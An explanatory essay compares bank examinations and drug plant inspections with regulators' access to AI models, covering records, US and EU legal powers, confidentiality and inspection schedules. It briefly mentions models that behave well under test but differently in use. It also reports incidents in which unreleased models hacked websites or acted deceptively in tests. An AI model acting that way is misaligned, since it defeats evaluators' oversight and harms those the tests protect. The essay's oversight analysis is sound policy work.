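# What regulator access to AI models can learn from bank examinations and drug plant inspections

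## What bank examiners, drug inspectors and AI regulators each need to know

In a bank examination, a supervisor reviews a bank, on site or remotely, under a standing legal power and without suspicion of wrongdoing. In a drug plant inspection, a drug regulator visits a factory or laboratory to check how a company makes and tests its medicines. Both depend on information the firm holds, because an outsider cannot examine a bank's loans or tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose. Model providers, the companies that develop AI models and either make them available or use them internally, likewise know far more about their models than outsiders do. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to demand some of that knowledge. Bank and drug regulators have made such demands for much longer, and some of their methods may carry over to AI.

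### Who examines and who inspects

Several agencies divide the work of examining American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines the other state-chartered banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks and leaves most of the others to national authorities.

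Bank examiners need to know whether a bank is sound. The OCC's *Examinations Overview* lists the competence of management, the quality of the bank's assets (mostly its loans) and compliance with banking rules as things to assess. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), part of its examiners' manual, divides soundness into six areas: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers ask for it) and exposure to market movements. Examiners grade each area from 1, the best, to 5, then grade the whole bank by judgement rather than by averaging. The manual states that examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees to reach this overall grade, a power that rests on federal statute.

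The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug plants all over the world if they supply the American market. In the European Union, inspectors from the national medicines agencies do most of this work. Drug inspectors have a narrower question than bank examiners. They need to know whether a plant makes a medicine the way the company says it does, and whether the test results are real. The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), its instructions for visits before it approves a drug, directs inspectors to check that the plant is ready for commercial production, that its methods match the company's application, and that the raw data support the application's figures. Inspectors also assess how seriously the company took quality while developing the drug.

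Drug regulators inspect factories because they need to know how a company made the tablets that were never tested. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a plain guide to the manufacturing rules, explains that testing usually destroys the tablet, so a company might test only 100 from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in every thousand were bad, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 would include none of them about nine times in ten.

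### Three sources of information

Bank examiners, drug inspectors and AI regulators can all draw on a firm's statements, its records and their own direct tests. Each source can confirm a fact or mislead, as one simple fact from each field illustrates.

Suppose a loan officer tells a bank examiner that the bank has lent a builder $2 million and that the builder is paying on time. The officer may be lying, or may be honest but relying on an old report. The examiner can look in the loan file for better evidence, such as a signed agreement, proof that the money left the bank, a valuation of the land and a payment history. But a dishonest banker can write up a file for a borrower who does not exist, or make a second loan to cover missed payments on the first so that the payment history looks clean. The examiner's remaining option is to ask the builder how much is outstanding, because the builder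 keeps a separate record of the debt and rarely has a reason to overstate it. Even this check fails if the builder is part of the fraud or the bank supplied a false address.

Examiners cannot do this for every loan. At the FDIC, they test a selection of transactions, and how many they test depends on how well the bank manages its risks. Once testing has shown that the bank's risk controls work, examiners can often rely on its internal reports for the rest.

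Suppose a drug company reports, in its application to sell a medicine, that a batch passed its purity test. The figure in the summary table comes from the output of a laboratory instrument, often a chromatogram, which is a trace with a peak for each substance in the sample. The FDA expects such records to have factual integrity, which means that the original trace produces the submitted number. It also expects contextual integrity, which means that the surrounding records support the number, such as a complete sequence of runs with no failing results. If a company tested the same sample five times, failed four times and submitted the fifth result, the number would be accurate but misleading, and an inspector who saw only the fifth trace would find nothing wrong.

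FDA inspectors can also collect samples at the plant and send them to the agency's own laboratories. This reduces their reliance on the company's paperwork but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to establish that the sample came from the right batch. The FDA tells inspectors to report any doubt about this as soon as possible. A clean sample is also weak evidence that a batch has no rare defects, as the 100 tablets illustrate.

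The third fact is that a model passed a safety evaluation, such as a test of whether it will help a user make a biological weapon. The provider announces the result, and its records might include the questions, the scores, the model version and the transcripts, which record the inputs, reasoning, actions and results of individual runs. These records could mislead in several ways that a drug inspector would recognise. The provider may have run the evaluation under many settings and reported the best score, or tested one version and released another.

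AI regulators may also have no records to check. In *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug-style approval would suit advanced AI, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observed that developers' documentation was inconsistent and incomplete, and that detailed records of internal testing might not exist.

The regulator can run the evaluation itself, but direct testing, usually the best evidence available for a loan or a tablet, is less reliable for a model than it looks. The test questions may have appeared in the training data, in which case a good score partly reflects memorisation. Training may also lead a model to behave well under test and differently in use. Carpenter and Ezell raise both problems, and they describe how a regulator could see every test and still be badly informed because the tests miss the dangerous behaviour. This is a harder problem than a forged loan file because it can arise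 even when everyone involved is honest.

An AI evaluation has no obvious equivalent of the builder, either. If a provider runs a test on its own computers and deletes the result, outsiders may well have no matching record. Some other facts about AI do leave traces elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies supplying computing power may be able to observe a large training run the developer has not reported.

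### What a model provider holds

The useful material is scattered across a provider's systems, and its main kinds answer different questions.

- Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, study it or alter it.
- Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned. It can reveal whether test questions leaked into training.
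- Evaluation results are the scores from tests and, if the provider kept them, the settings, the failed runs and the versions of the model behind those scores.
- Usage logs record who used the model, when and for what. They may cover the provider's own staff as well as its customers.
- Transcripts let a reader follow what an AI agent did on a particular task, step by step.
- Internal messages are the emails and chats in which staff argue about whether a worrying result was real and whether to release the model anyway.

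Most of this has some parallel in bank examinations and drug inspections. Usage logs are a little like a bank's transaction records, and evaluation results are a little like laboratory data. Model weights are different because a copy of them is the model itself, while a copy of a loan file is only evidence about a loan. A regulator that took away a copy of the weights would therefore create another target for theft.

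### Where the comparison breaks down

Public debate has mostly been about borrowing another part of drug law, the licence before release. In testimony to Congress in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked for an FDA-like regime for AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems. Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of arrangement approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

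This works for drugs because the regulator can already identify the product (a particular molecule) and who is developing it. A company also cannot easily hide a clinical trial, since the molecule is on file with the FDA and hospitals take part. And doctors have studied the main dangers, such as liver damage, for decades and have standard ways to measure them.

Drug-style approval fits AI models poorly. Customers and other developers can retrain a model on new material or build software around it, and either can change its abilities, so it is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs fresh approval. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a meeting of specialists in drug regulation and AI, similarly contrasts a drug,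 "a fixed object", with AI systems that keep changing after release. It adds that FDA staff and the manufacturer agree in advance on an end point, the measured outcome that decides whether a drug has worked. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent, and its makers seldom make claims specific enough to test.

A check only at the point of sale would also miss risks that arise earlier. A drug that fails in development does little harm, but an unreleased model can be stolen, as Carpenter and Ezell note. They ask whether approval might have to begin with training. A provider can also use a model internally months before any customer sees it.

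These objections are serious, but Carpenter and Ezell do not treat them as proof that approval could never work, and they expect better testing methods to help. The drug system is also less complete than its reputation suggests. They cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

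The banking comparison has its own limits. A loan has a counterparty and a value in money, so an examiner can add up the losses on a thousand loans and compare the total with the bank's capital. No one has a unit for adding up a model's risks. American bank supervisors have also shared a rating system since 1979, while AI regulators have no system as well established.

### Why records and access are still worth comparing

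Few of these objections apply to a duty to keep records and show them to a regulator. A regulator could require providers to keep every evaluation run, including failures, with the date and model version, without any agreement on what score is safe. Such a rule would be useful now, and more useful if people ever agreed on a test.

Banking supervision already works roughly like this. A bank needs a charter to open, but examiners read the files on ordinary loans after the bank makes them rather than approving each loan beforehand. American drug law also began with inspection. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962.

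The AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that documentation requirements would help outside auditors and investigators, and would change how companies build their systems. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide than drug approval for general-purpose models.

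The FDA gets careful records partly because it can refuse to approve a drug, and a company with more drugs in development has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Carpenter and Ezell think that a regulator's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on that veto. Without one, a record-keeping duty could turn into paperwork that companies do badly. Bank supervisors have leverage of a different kind. When an examination lowers a bank's overall grade to 3 or worse, the FDIC tells its management to obtain the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change the balance sheet. An AI regulator would probably need similar leverage over providers, and the case for requiring records looks much weaker without it.

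Cost is the other worry. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, Juneja and Sane (2026) warn that asking banks that use AI for more and more documentation would push them towards whichever models are easiest to document. They propose that the bank's systems log each decision as it happens, with the model version, the information it received and any human override, so that examiners can study behaviour instead of validation reports. They support this with a worked example about debt collection, not data from a trial. The banks they discuss also rent their models, whereas a provider that builds its own has the weights and the version history. Their distinction between logs and reports is still useful for providers, because a log that the system writes as it runs should cost less than a report that staff write for the regulator, and be harder to embellish.

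## Legal powers to demand information, and duties to keep it confidential

Requiring AI providers to keep good records would achieve little if regulators had no right to read them. American bank examiners may see almost anything a bank holds. Drug inspectors have a broad right to inspect, with exceptions that Congress wrote into the statute. European Union officials have several powers over AI models, each with its own conditions, but have been able to use them only since August 2026. For AI, federal officials in the United States have relied on a voluntary review and on consumer protection law. Firms fear that what they show a regulator will reach competitors, opponents in court or thieves.

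### What bank examiners may see

Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The section does not list the records examiners may see, so a bank cannot withhold a document because Congress didn't mention it, and Congress did not have to rewrite the power when banks replaced ledgers with databases.

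OCC examiners do not need to suspect wrongdoing to examine a national bank. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, decides when an examination is necessary. Under section 484, state officials may review a national bank's records only to enforce state unclaimed property laws, and only with reasonable cause to believe that the bank has broken them. American law tightly restricts who may examine a national bank, but there are hardly any limits on what the examiner may see.

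A bank could still hide a problem in a company under the same ownership, for example by selling that company its worst loans. Section 481 addresses this by letting examiners look into an affiliate as far as needed to show how it deals with the bank and how those dealings affect the bank.

Section 1820 of the federal banking statutes (govinfo, *Title 12—Banks and Banking*) gives FDIC examiners the same power to thoroughly examine the banks they supervise. They can also make a special examination of any insured bank, including one that another agency normally examines, when the FDIC's board decides that it needs to know the bank's condition for insurance purposes. During any examination, the agencies may take sworn testimony about the bank's affairs or ownership and issue subpoenas. Sworn testimony is most useful when documents are missing. For example, if a loan committee kept no minutes,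 an examiner can ask each member under oath why the committee approved the loan.

Banks buy much of their computing from other companies, which could put important records out of regulators' reach. The Bank Service Company Act, also in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, prevents this. When a bank pays an outside company to perform certain banking services, its regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or the work starting, whichever comes first. Before Congress amended the law in 1978, a bank could not use a supplier until both the bank and the supplier had assured the regulator that the work would be open to examination.

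The Act covers the work a supplier does for the bank and does not obviously give regulators access to the rest of the supplier's business. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because a model provider may rent computers from a cloud company and pay another firm to run safety tests. The regulator could then see the cloud company's records of a training run, or the testing firm's transcripts, without gaining access to information about either company's other customers.

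### What drug inspectors may see

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA inspectors enter a drug factory or warehouse at reasonable times, after showing their credentials and giving the person in charge a written notice. They must inspect within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner. Like bank examiners, they do not need to suspect a violation. The Act does not define "reasonable", and companies have long disputed some of the FDA's interpretations of the word, such as its view that inspectors may take photographs.

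In plants that make human medicines, inspectors may see any records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether a drug breaks the law, for instance because the company made it under poor conditions. But Congress barred them from demanding financial data, pricing data, or sales data other than shipment records. They may check the qualifications of technical and professional staff but not other personnel data. They also may not demand research data, except on new drugs and some other products for which companies already have to keep records and report to the FDA.

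Most of these exclusions make sense for a drug plant, since an inspector can tell whether a tablet is sound without knowing its price. They would work badly for an AI provider. Staff bonuses tied to a launch date, for example, might help explain why a company released a model despite a worrying test result. An exclusion for research would be worse, because it could keep inspectors from seeing a provider's most capable model until its release.

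Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand records before an inspection or in place of one. It must describe the records sufficiently and allow the company a reasonable time to provide them, and the company bears the cost. The FDA can demand only records that inspectors could have seen on site, so the exclusions still apply.

In June 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on remote regulatory assessments. Some are compulsory, mainly demands for records under section 704. Others are voluntary, such as a live video tour of a production line or a screen-sharing session in which staff show FDA officials electronic records. The FDA does not treat a remote assessment as an inspection. If a company declines a voluntary one, the agency can send inspectors instead.

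Remote assessment would seem to suit AI providers, whose important records are nearly all digital, but an official watching a shared screen sees only the folders that the employee chooses to open. An inspector in the building can also ask about computers that the employee hasn't shown them.

### The European AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. Their duties began in August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

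The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and for any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports as examples. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, describe the information and set a deadline. A provider that gives misleading answers can be fined.

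The Commission doesn't need any suspicion at this step, so it could send the same questions to many providers as a routine check. Christoph thinks that questioning every company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice would expose gaps in how they follow it before those gaps became accepted practice. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

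The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before sending a formal request for information or asking for access to a model. For model access, the European Commission's *Article 92*, the text of the Act's provision on evaluations, lists the subjects of the dialogue. They include the provider's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The AI Office can skip the dialogue, and it doesn't need a triggering event to open one.

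The next step, an evaluation of the model under Article 92, does need a reason. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert. The word "particularly" means that the office does not have to wait for an alert. When it is investigating systemic risk, it also does not have to show that a request for documents has failed.

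Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. It also mentions other "appropriate technical means", including source code, but does not refer to weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, is more specific. Its list of possible access includes:

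- APIs, which give evaluators black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see how the model produced them.
- Source code, which lets them read the software that runs the model or surrounds it.
- Weights, which allow white-box access, meaning that evaluators can also study the model's internal workings.
- The infrastructure that hosts the model.
- The state of the system during use, which evaluators may inspect and change as they interact with the model.

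Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. It must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. The Commission may also set minimum speeds and capacity. Without these minimums, a provider could technically comply by offering an interface so slow that evaluators could run only a few tests.

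The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through a public call for expressions of interest, from a standing list produced by such a call, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, so the Commission could appoint an evaluator with recent commercial ties to the industry. A strict ban, however, might leave very few candidates, since according to Christoph few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

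The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an online copy of the regulation, lists 10 August 2026 as the date of its entry into force, eight days after enforcement began.

None of these provisions lets officials enter the premises of a general-purpose model provider. Articles 91 and 92 cover requests for information and access to the model, and the implementing regulation adds no right to search an office. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could presumably log in remotely, or visit by invitation, but they could not arrive uninvited and ask to see a particular engineer's files. The omission looks deliberate, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest platforms.

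The AI Office may have an indirect route to on-site inspections. It also enforces the rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider made the underlying model, and EU product law allows market surveillance authorities to inspect sites. It is unclear how far the AI Office could use this route to get evidence about the model itself.

So far the AI Office has preferred talking with providers to using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and said that they would continue, and if anything intensify, after August 2026. It said it would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

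Informal meetings make sense while both sides are still working out what a useful safety test looks like, and engineers may explain a problem more freely in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have edited. The AI Office is also small for its task, by Christoph's account. But the fines for misleading information apply to formal requests under Article 91, so it is less clear what a provider risks by giving a vague or selective answer in an informal meeting. A bank examiner's conversation with a loan officer can be just as informal, but it takes place during an examination in which the examiner could ask the same question under oath.

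Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that sign the code of practice can expect more trust, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to supply more detail. The FDIC also demands less of well-run banks, but only after testing their controls, whereas a provider that signs the code has only promised to follow it.

### Voluntary review and subpoenas in the United States

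In a June 2026 order on AI, President Trump asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A voluntary framework sets out how the government will review them. Officials finished it by their 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

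That month, at a meeting with a few technology companies, officials said they would not publish the framework. Semafor reported industry worries that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

More than two dozen organisations from left and right then asked the White House to release the document, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the document and the government's account of its legal authority. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

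In November the independence of federal AI safety officials came into question. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that officials at the federal AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Without the text, only a small group can say what reviewers may see, what is off limits to them, or what they may do with the results. A provider can in principle refuse to take part. But if Thierer is right that the review amounts to a licence in practice, companies are under pressure to take part as if the law required it, without the limits that a statute such as section 704 would set.

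The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

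The FTC widened its investigation on 26 October by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency also plans to send demands to more organisations. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

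These subpoenas come closer to a bank examiner's powers than anything in the White House framework, since they can compel documents and testimony. But the FTC is conducting an investigation rather than an examination, so it must identify the conduct it is investigating, and it gathers evidence with possible litigation in mind. Its authority here concerns unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. That clearly covers a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but it less easily covers a dangerous model used only internally. The FTC also issued its demands after the incidents, when some of the most useful records might already have been lost.

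### Trade secrets, legal advice and weights

Companies can fairly object that all of these powers put their confidential information at risk. A regulator could leak a provider's training methods to a rival, a lawsuit could expose legal advice that the provider shared with the regulator in confidence, and thieves could steal model weights from a government computer.

Bank regulators protect ordinary business secrets mainly by keeping the whole examination process private, and they treat reports, ratings and related material as confidential supervisory information. Chan Robles' *Title 12*, a copy of the banking regulations, includes the Federal Reserve rule on when the agency may share this information with the bank concerned and with other regulators. The bank must also keep the information secret, so it cannot show its rating to investors or publish a favourable report. OpenJurist's *18 USC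 1906* reproduces the law that makes it a criminal offence for an examiner to reveal borrowers' names, or the collateral for their loans, to unauthorised people.

This arrangement encourages banks to be open with examiners, but depositors and researchers cannot see what the examiners found, so they cannot easily judge whether the examiners did their job. Section 481 contains one exception. If a national bank has not satisfied the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice. An AI regulator would probably need a broader exception, because outside researchers have found many of the known problems with models.

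Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, so that clients will speak frankly. Under the usual American rule, a client who voluntarily shows such a document to the government can no longer use the privilege to withhold it from anyone else. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court decision that disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". If a bank showed an examiner its lawyers' doubts about a loan programme, borrowers suing the bank might later use those doubts as evidence.

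Congress removed this risk for banks in 2006. Under section 1828(x), a bank that gives information to a banking regulator as part of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks do not have to choose between making a mandatory disclosure and protecting their legal advice. Section 1821(t) preserves the privilege when one agency passes the material to another. An article on JD Supra, a website for law firms' publications, says that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's own lawyers. It advises banks to put on record that such an interview does not waive privilege for other purposes.

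Section 1828(x) protects a bank that hands over legal advice, but regulators and law firms disagree about whether a bank must do so. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a memorandum by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, quotes the agencies' claims at length, including the Federal Reserve general counsel's 2012 claim to "complete and unfettered access", even to material that would otherwise be privileged. The firms respond that, under Supreme Court precedent, a statute displaces a long-established right such as attorney-client privilege only if Congress says so clearly, and a general power to examine a bank's affairs does not mention privilege. They also point out that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission respect valid claims of privilege and still enforce the law.

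The firms represent banks and so have an interest in the answer, but their argument is serious, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged in 1997 that the courts would have to settle the question. In practice, a bank is under heavy pressure to hand over the documents whatever the law requires, because it has to deal with its examiners year after year.

Model providers do not have this protection when they share legal advice with the AI Office or with reviewers in Washington, because section 1828(x) covers only disclosures to banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The risk of waiving privilege is probably greatest in a voluntary review, because American courts tend to be more willing to preserve privilege when an agency has compelled the disclosure. A short statute modelled on section 1828(x) would solve the problem with little disadvantage to anyone except future litigants.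 It could leave open whether the regulator may demand privileged documents.

Drug law protects trade secrets with criminal penalties. Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits anyone from exploiting a trade secret learned through an FDA inspection, or from revealing it outside the Department of Health and Human Services except where a court case under the Act requires it. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers federal employees generally, has the same maximum sentence, and a convicted employee also loses their job.

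Criminal penalties are a reasonable response to careless or corrupt officials, but they do not stop a hacker from breaking into the agency. This gap is tolerable in drug regulation because someone who stole the description of a manufacturing process would still need a factory, skilled staff and regulatory approval before selling the drug. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it.

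The best protection for weights is therefore to leave them where they are. A drug inspector studies a production line without taking it away, and an AI evaluator could work on the provider's own machines, or in a secure facility, with no means of copying the weights out. The EU regulation refers to access to weights but neither requires nor rules out a copy. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment, and the expert must maintain them throughout it.

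### What industry asked for and what it got

The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objected to much of the EU's draft regulation in its April 2026 consultation response (CCIA Europe, 2026). It called the proposed access to models unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the regulation to make APIs the preferred method of access and to state that any access to a model, even through an API, is a last resort. It also objected to the draft's reference to everything that employees can access.

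The final text keeps that reference, and its list of possible forms of access remains open-ended. But "unlimited" overstates the Commission's power. Article 92 restricts the reasons for an evaluation, and access must suit the evaluation's objectives. When the Commission is only checking compliance, model access is already close to a last resort, because the information gathered under Article 91 must first have proved insufficient. CCIA Europe has a stronger case on investigations of systemic risk, where the Act contains no such condition.

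The argument about logging is more evenly balanced. CCIA Europe said the draft would let the Commission make a provider disable and remove any logging that could record officials' access to the model. It argued that providers need these logs to detect intruders and to meet their own cybersecurity duties under the Act. The Commission has a good reason for wanting privacy, since a provider that could read the evaluators' questions could train its next model to answer them. A bank also learns which loan has attracted interest when an examiner asks for the file, but it cannot change whether the borrower paid on time.

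The final regulation lets the Commission order a provider to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and it no longer mentions removal. Both sides may still lack a full record of who accessed the weights while logging is off. CCIA Europe suggested running evaluations in a controlled environment with logging left on. Alternatively, the Commission or a third party could hold the logs, so that investigators could consult them after a breach without the provider seeing the evaluation questions.

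CCIA Europe also worried about the Commission's case file, which may contain other companies' secrets. A provider can ask to see the file once the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. Under the final regulation, the provider receives the documents cited in the findings with confidential parts removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who have agreed to terms of disclosure see unredacted documents. The Commission can require them to read some documents at its offices, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them.

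The association's other requests had mixed results.

| Concern about the draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum of 14 days to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| A 50-page limit on the answer | A waiver for complex cases | The limit stays, but annexes of evidence do not normally count towards it |
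| One week to oppose release of information that a company calls confidential | Extensions for large or complex sets of documents | One week |
| No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object on grounds such as expertise or neutrality | Providers may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss an expert if the proof is unequivocal |
| Direct appointment of experts from the scientific panel | Open procurement, and independence from the Commission and the AI Board | Direct appointment stays |
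| Weak security rules for experts | Mandatory protocols that the Commission verifies, and deletion of data after the contract | The Commission must assess protocols, experts must maintain them, and the Act's data security rules extend to experts |
| No say over how providers share live data | Consultation with the provider | The Commission may invite the provider to suggest methods |

The entry on expert security gives the industry more than it first appears to, because the regulation applies Article 78(2) of the AI Act to experts. That article requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it.

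Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may issue an urgent order against a provider, which can keep a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. This is the power that CCIA Europe most clearly regarded as unlawful. It argued that EU law provides for such orders against AI systems but not against the models they are built on, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law does not contain. If the power stayed, it wanted a right to be heard and a requirement for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power and added neither condition, so a provider that receives an urgent order may well argue in court that the power is unlawful.

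## Who examines, how often and with how much notice

The largest American banks have examiners assigned to them year-round. A drug plant may go years between inspections, although in the United States the inspectors usually arrive without warning. AI developers have mostly chosen their own outside assessors and agreed on the terms in advance. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside assessment of the biggest developers, but they would still hire the assessors themselves.

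### The permanent team at a large bank

Section 1820 of the federal banking statutes requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. The interval can be up to 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets, enough capital and good examination ratings.

A bank with trillions of dollars in assets is too large to examine in one visit a year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking groups. The OCC has tended to station examiners at large banks' offices, while British regulators have tended to work from their own. In both arrangements, the same people follow a bank long enough to learn who really makes the decisions and which internal reports to distrust.

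The OCC's examiners plan their work at a large bank a year at a time. The examiner in charge writes a strategy that assigns most of the team's hours to the riskiest parts of the business. The team might review commercial property loans in March and cybersecurity in June, for example. Before each review, it sends the bank a request letter listing the documents it wants and when it wants them. For the property loan review, the list might include the lending policy, a list of the largest loans and the minutes of the committee that approved them.

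The examiners then read the documents, pick a sample of loans and interview the staff responsible. They finish with an exit meeting, where they tell managers what they found, and managers can dispute any errors in the findings or promise to fix problems. Written findings follow, and the board of directors receives a full report of examination at least once in each cycle.

The interviews are often quite informal. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015), a study of supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as a typical question. It would be a good question to ask at an AI developer, because a file might show that the safety team approved a model's release but not that two of its members objected until the day before.

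A request letter also gives a bank time to prepare. A banker who knows that examiners will read the property loans in March can tidy those files in February. A permanent team makes this harder because its examiners can ask for something else the same afternoon, and the tidied file may contradict what the bank told them in October. But even 20 examiners cannot read everything that a bank with 200,000 employees writes down, so they rely on the bank's staff to find and summarise most of it.

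### Drug inspections and the value of surprise

The FDA has far too many plants to watch continuously, so it ranks them by risk. In 2012 Congress replaced a requirement to inspect American drug plants every two years with a risk-based schedule for both domestic and foreign plants. Under the statute, the FDA must consider a plant's compliance history, its recalls, the inherent risk of its drugs and whether the agency has inspected it in the past four years. A factory that makes sterile injections and recalled a batch last year should rank well above one that makes a mild skin cream and has a clean record.

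Inspectors at an American plant hand over a written notice, then usually walk through the plant early in the visit, before managers have had much time to prepare. There they can see things that no document would show, such as a worker filling in a form for a step that has not happened yet.

The FDA divides a plant's work into six systems for inspection: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and the laboratory. A full inspection covers at least four systems and a shorter one at least two, always including quality. At the end, the inspectors give managers a written list of observations, known as a Form 483. The company generally has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its response before deciding whether to issue a warning letter.

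The FDA long gave foreign drug plants more notice of inspections than American ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House committee in December 2019 that foreign plants generally got about 12 weeks' notice when inspectors were travelling from the United States. The FDA almost never announced visits to American plants. The difference was partly practical, since inspectors need visas and might travel for a day only to find the production line idle. But inspectors told the GAO that the notice gave companies time to fix or hide problems.

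In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on trials in India and China. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at American ones, even though the foreign plants knew when inspectors were coming.

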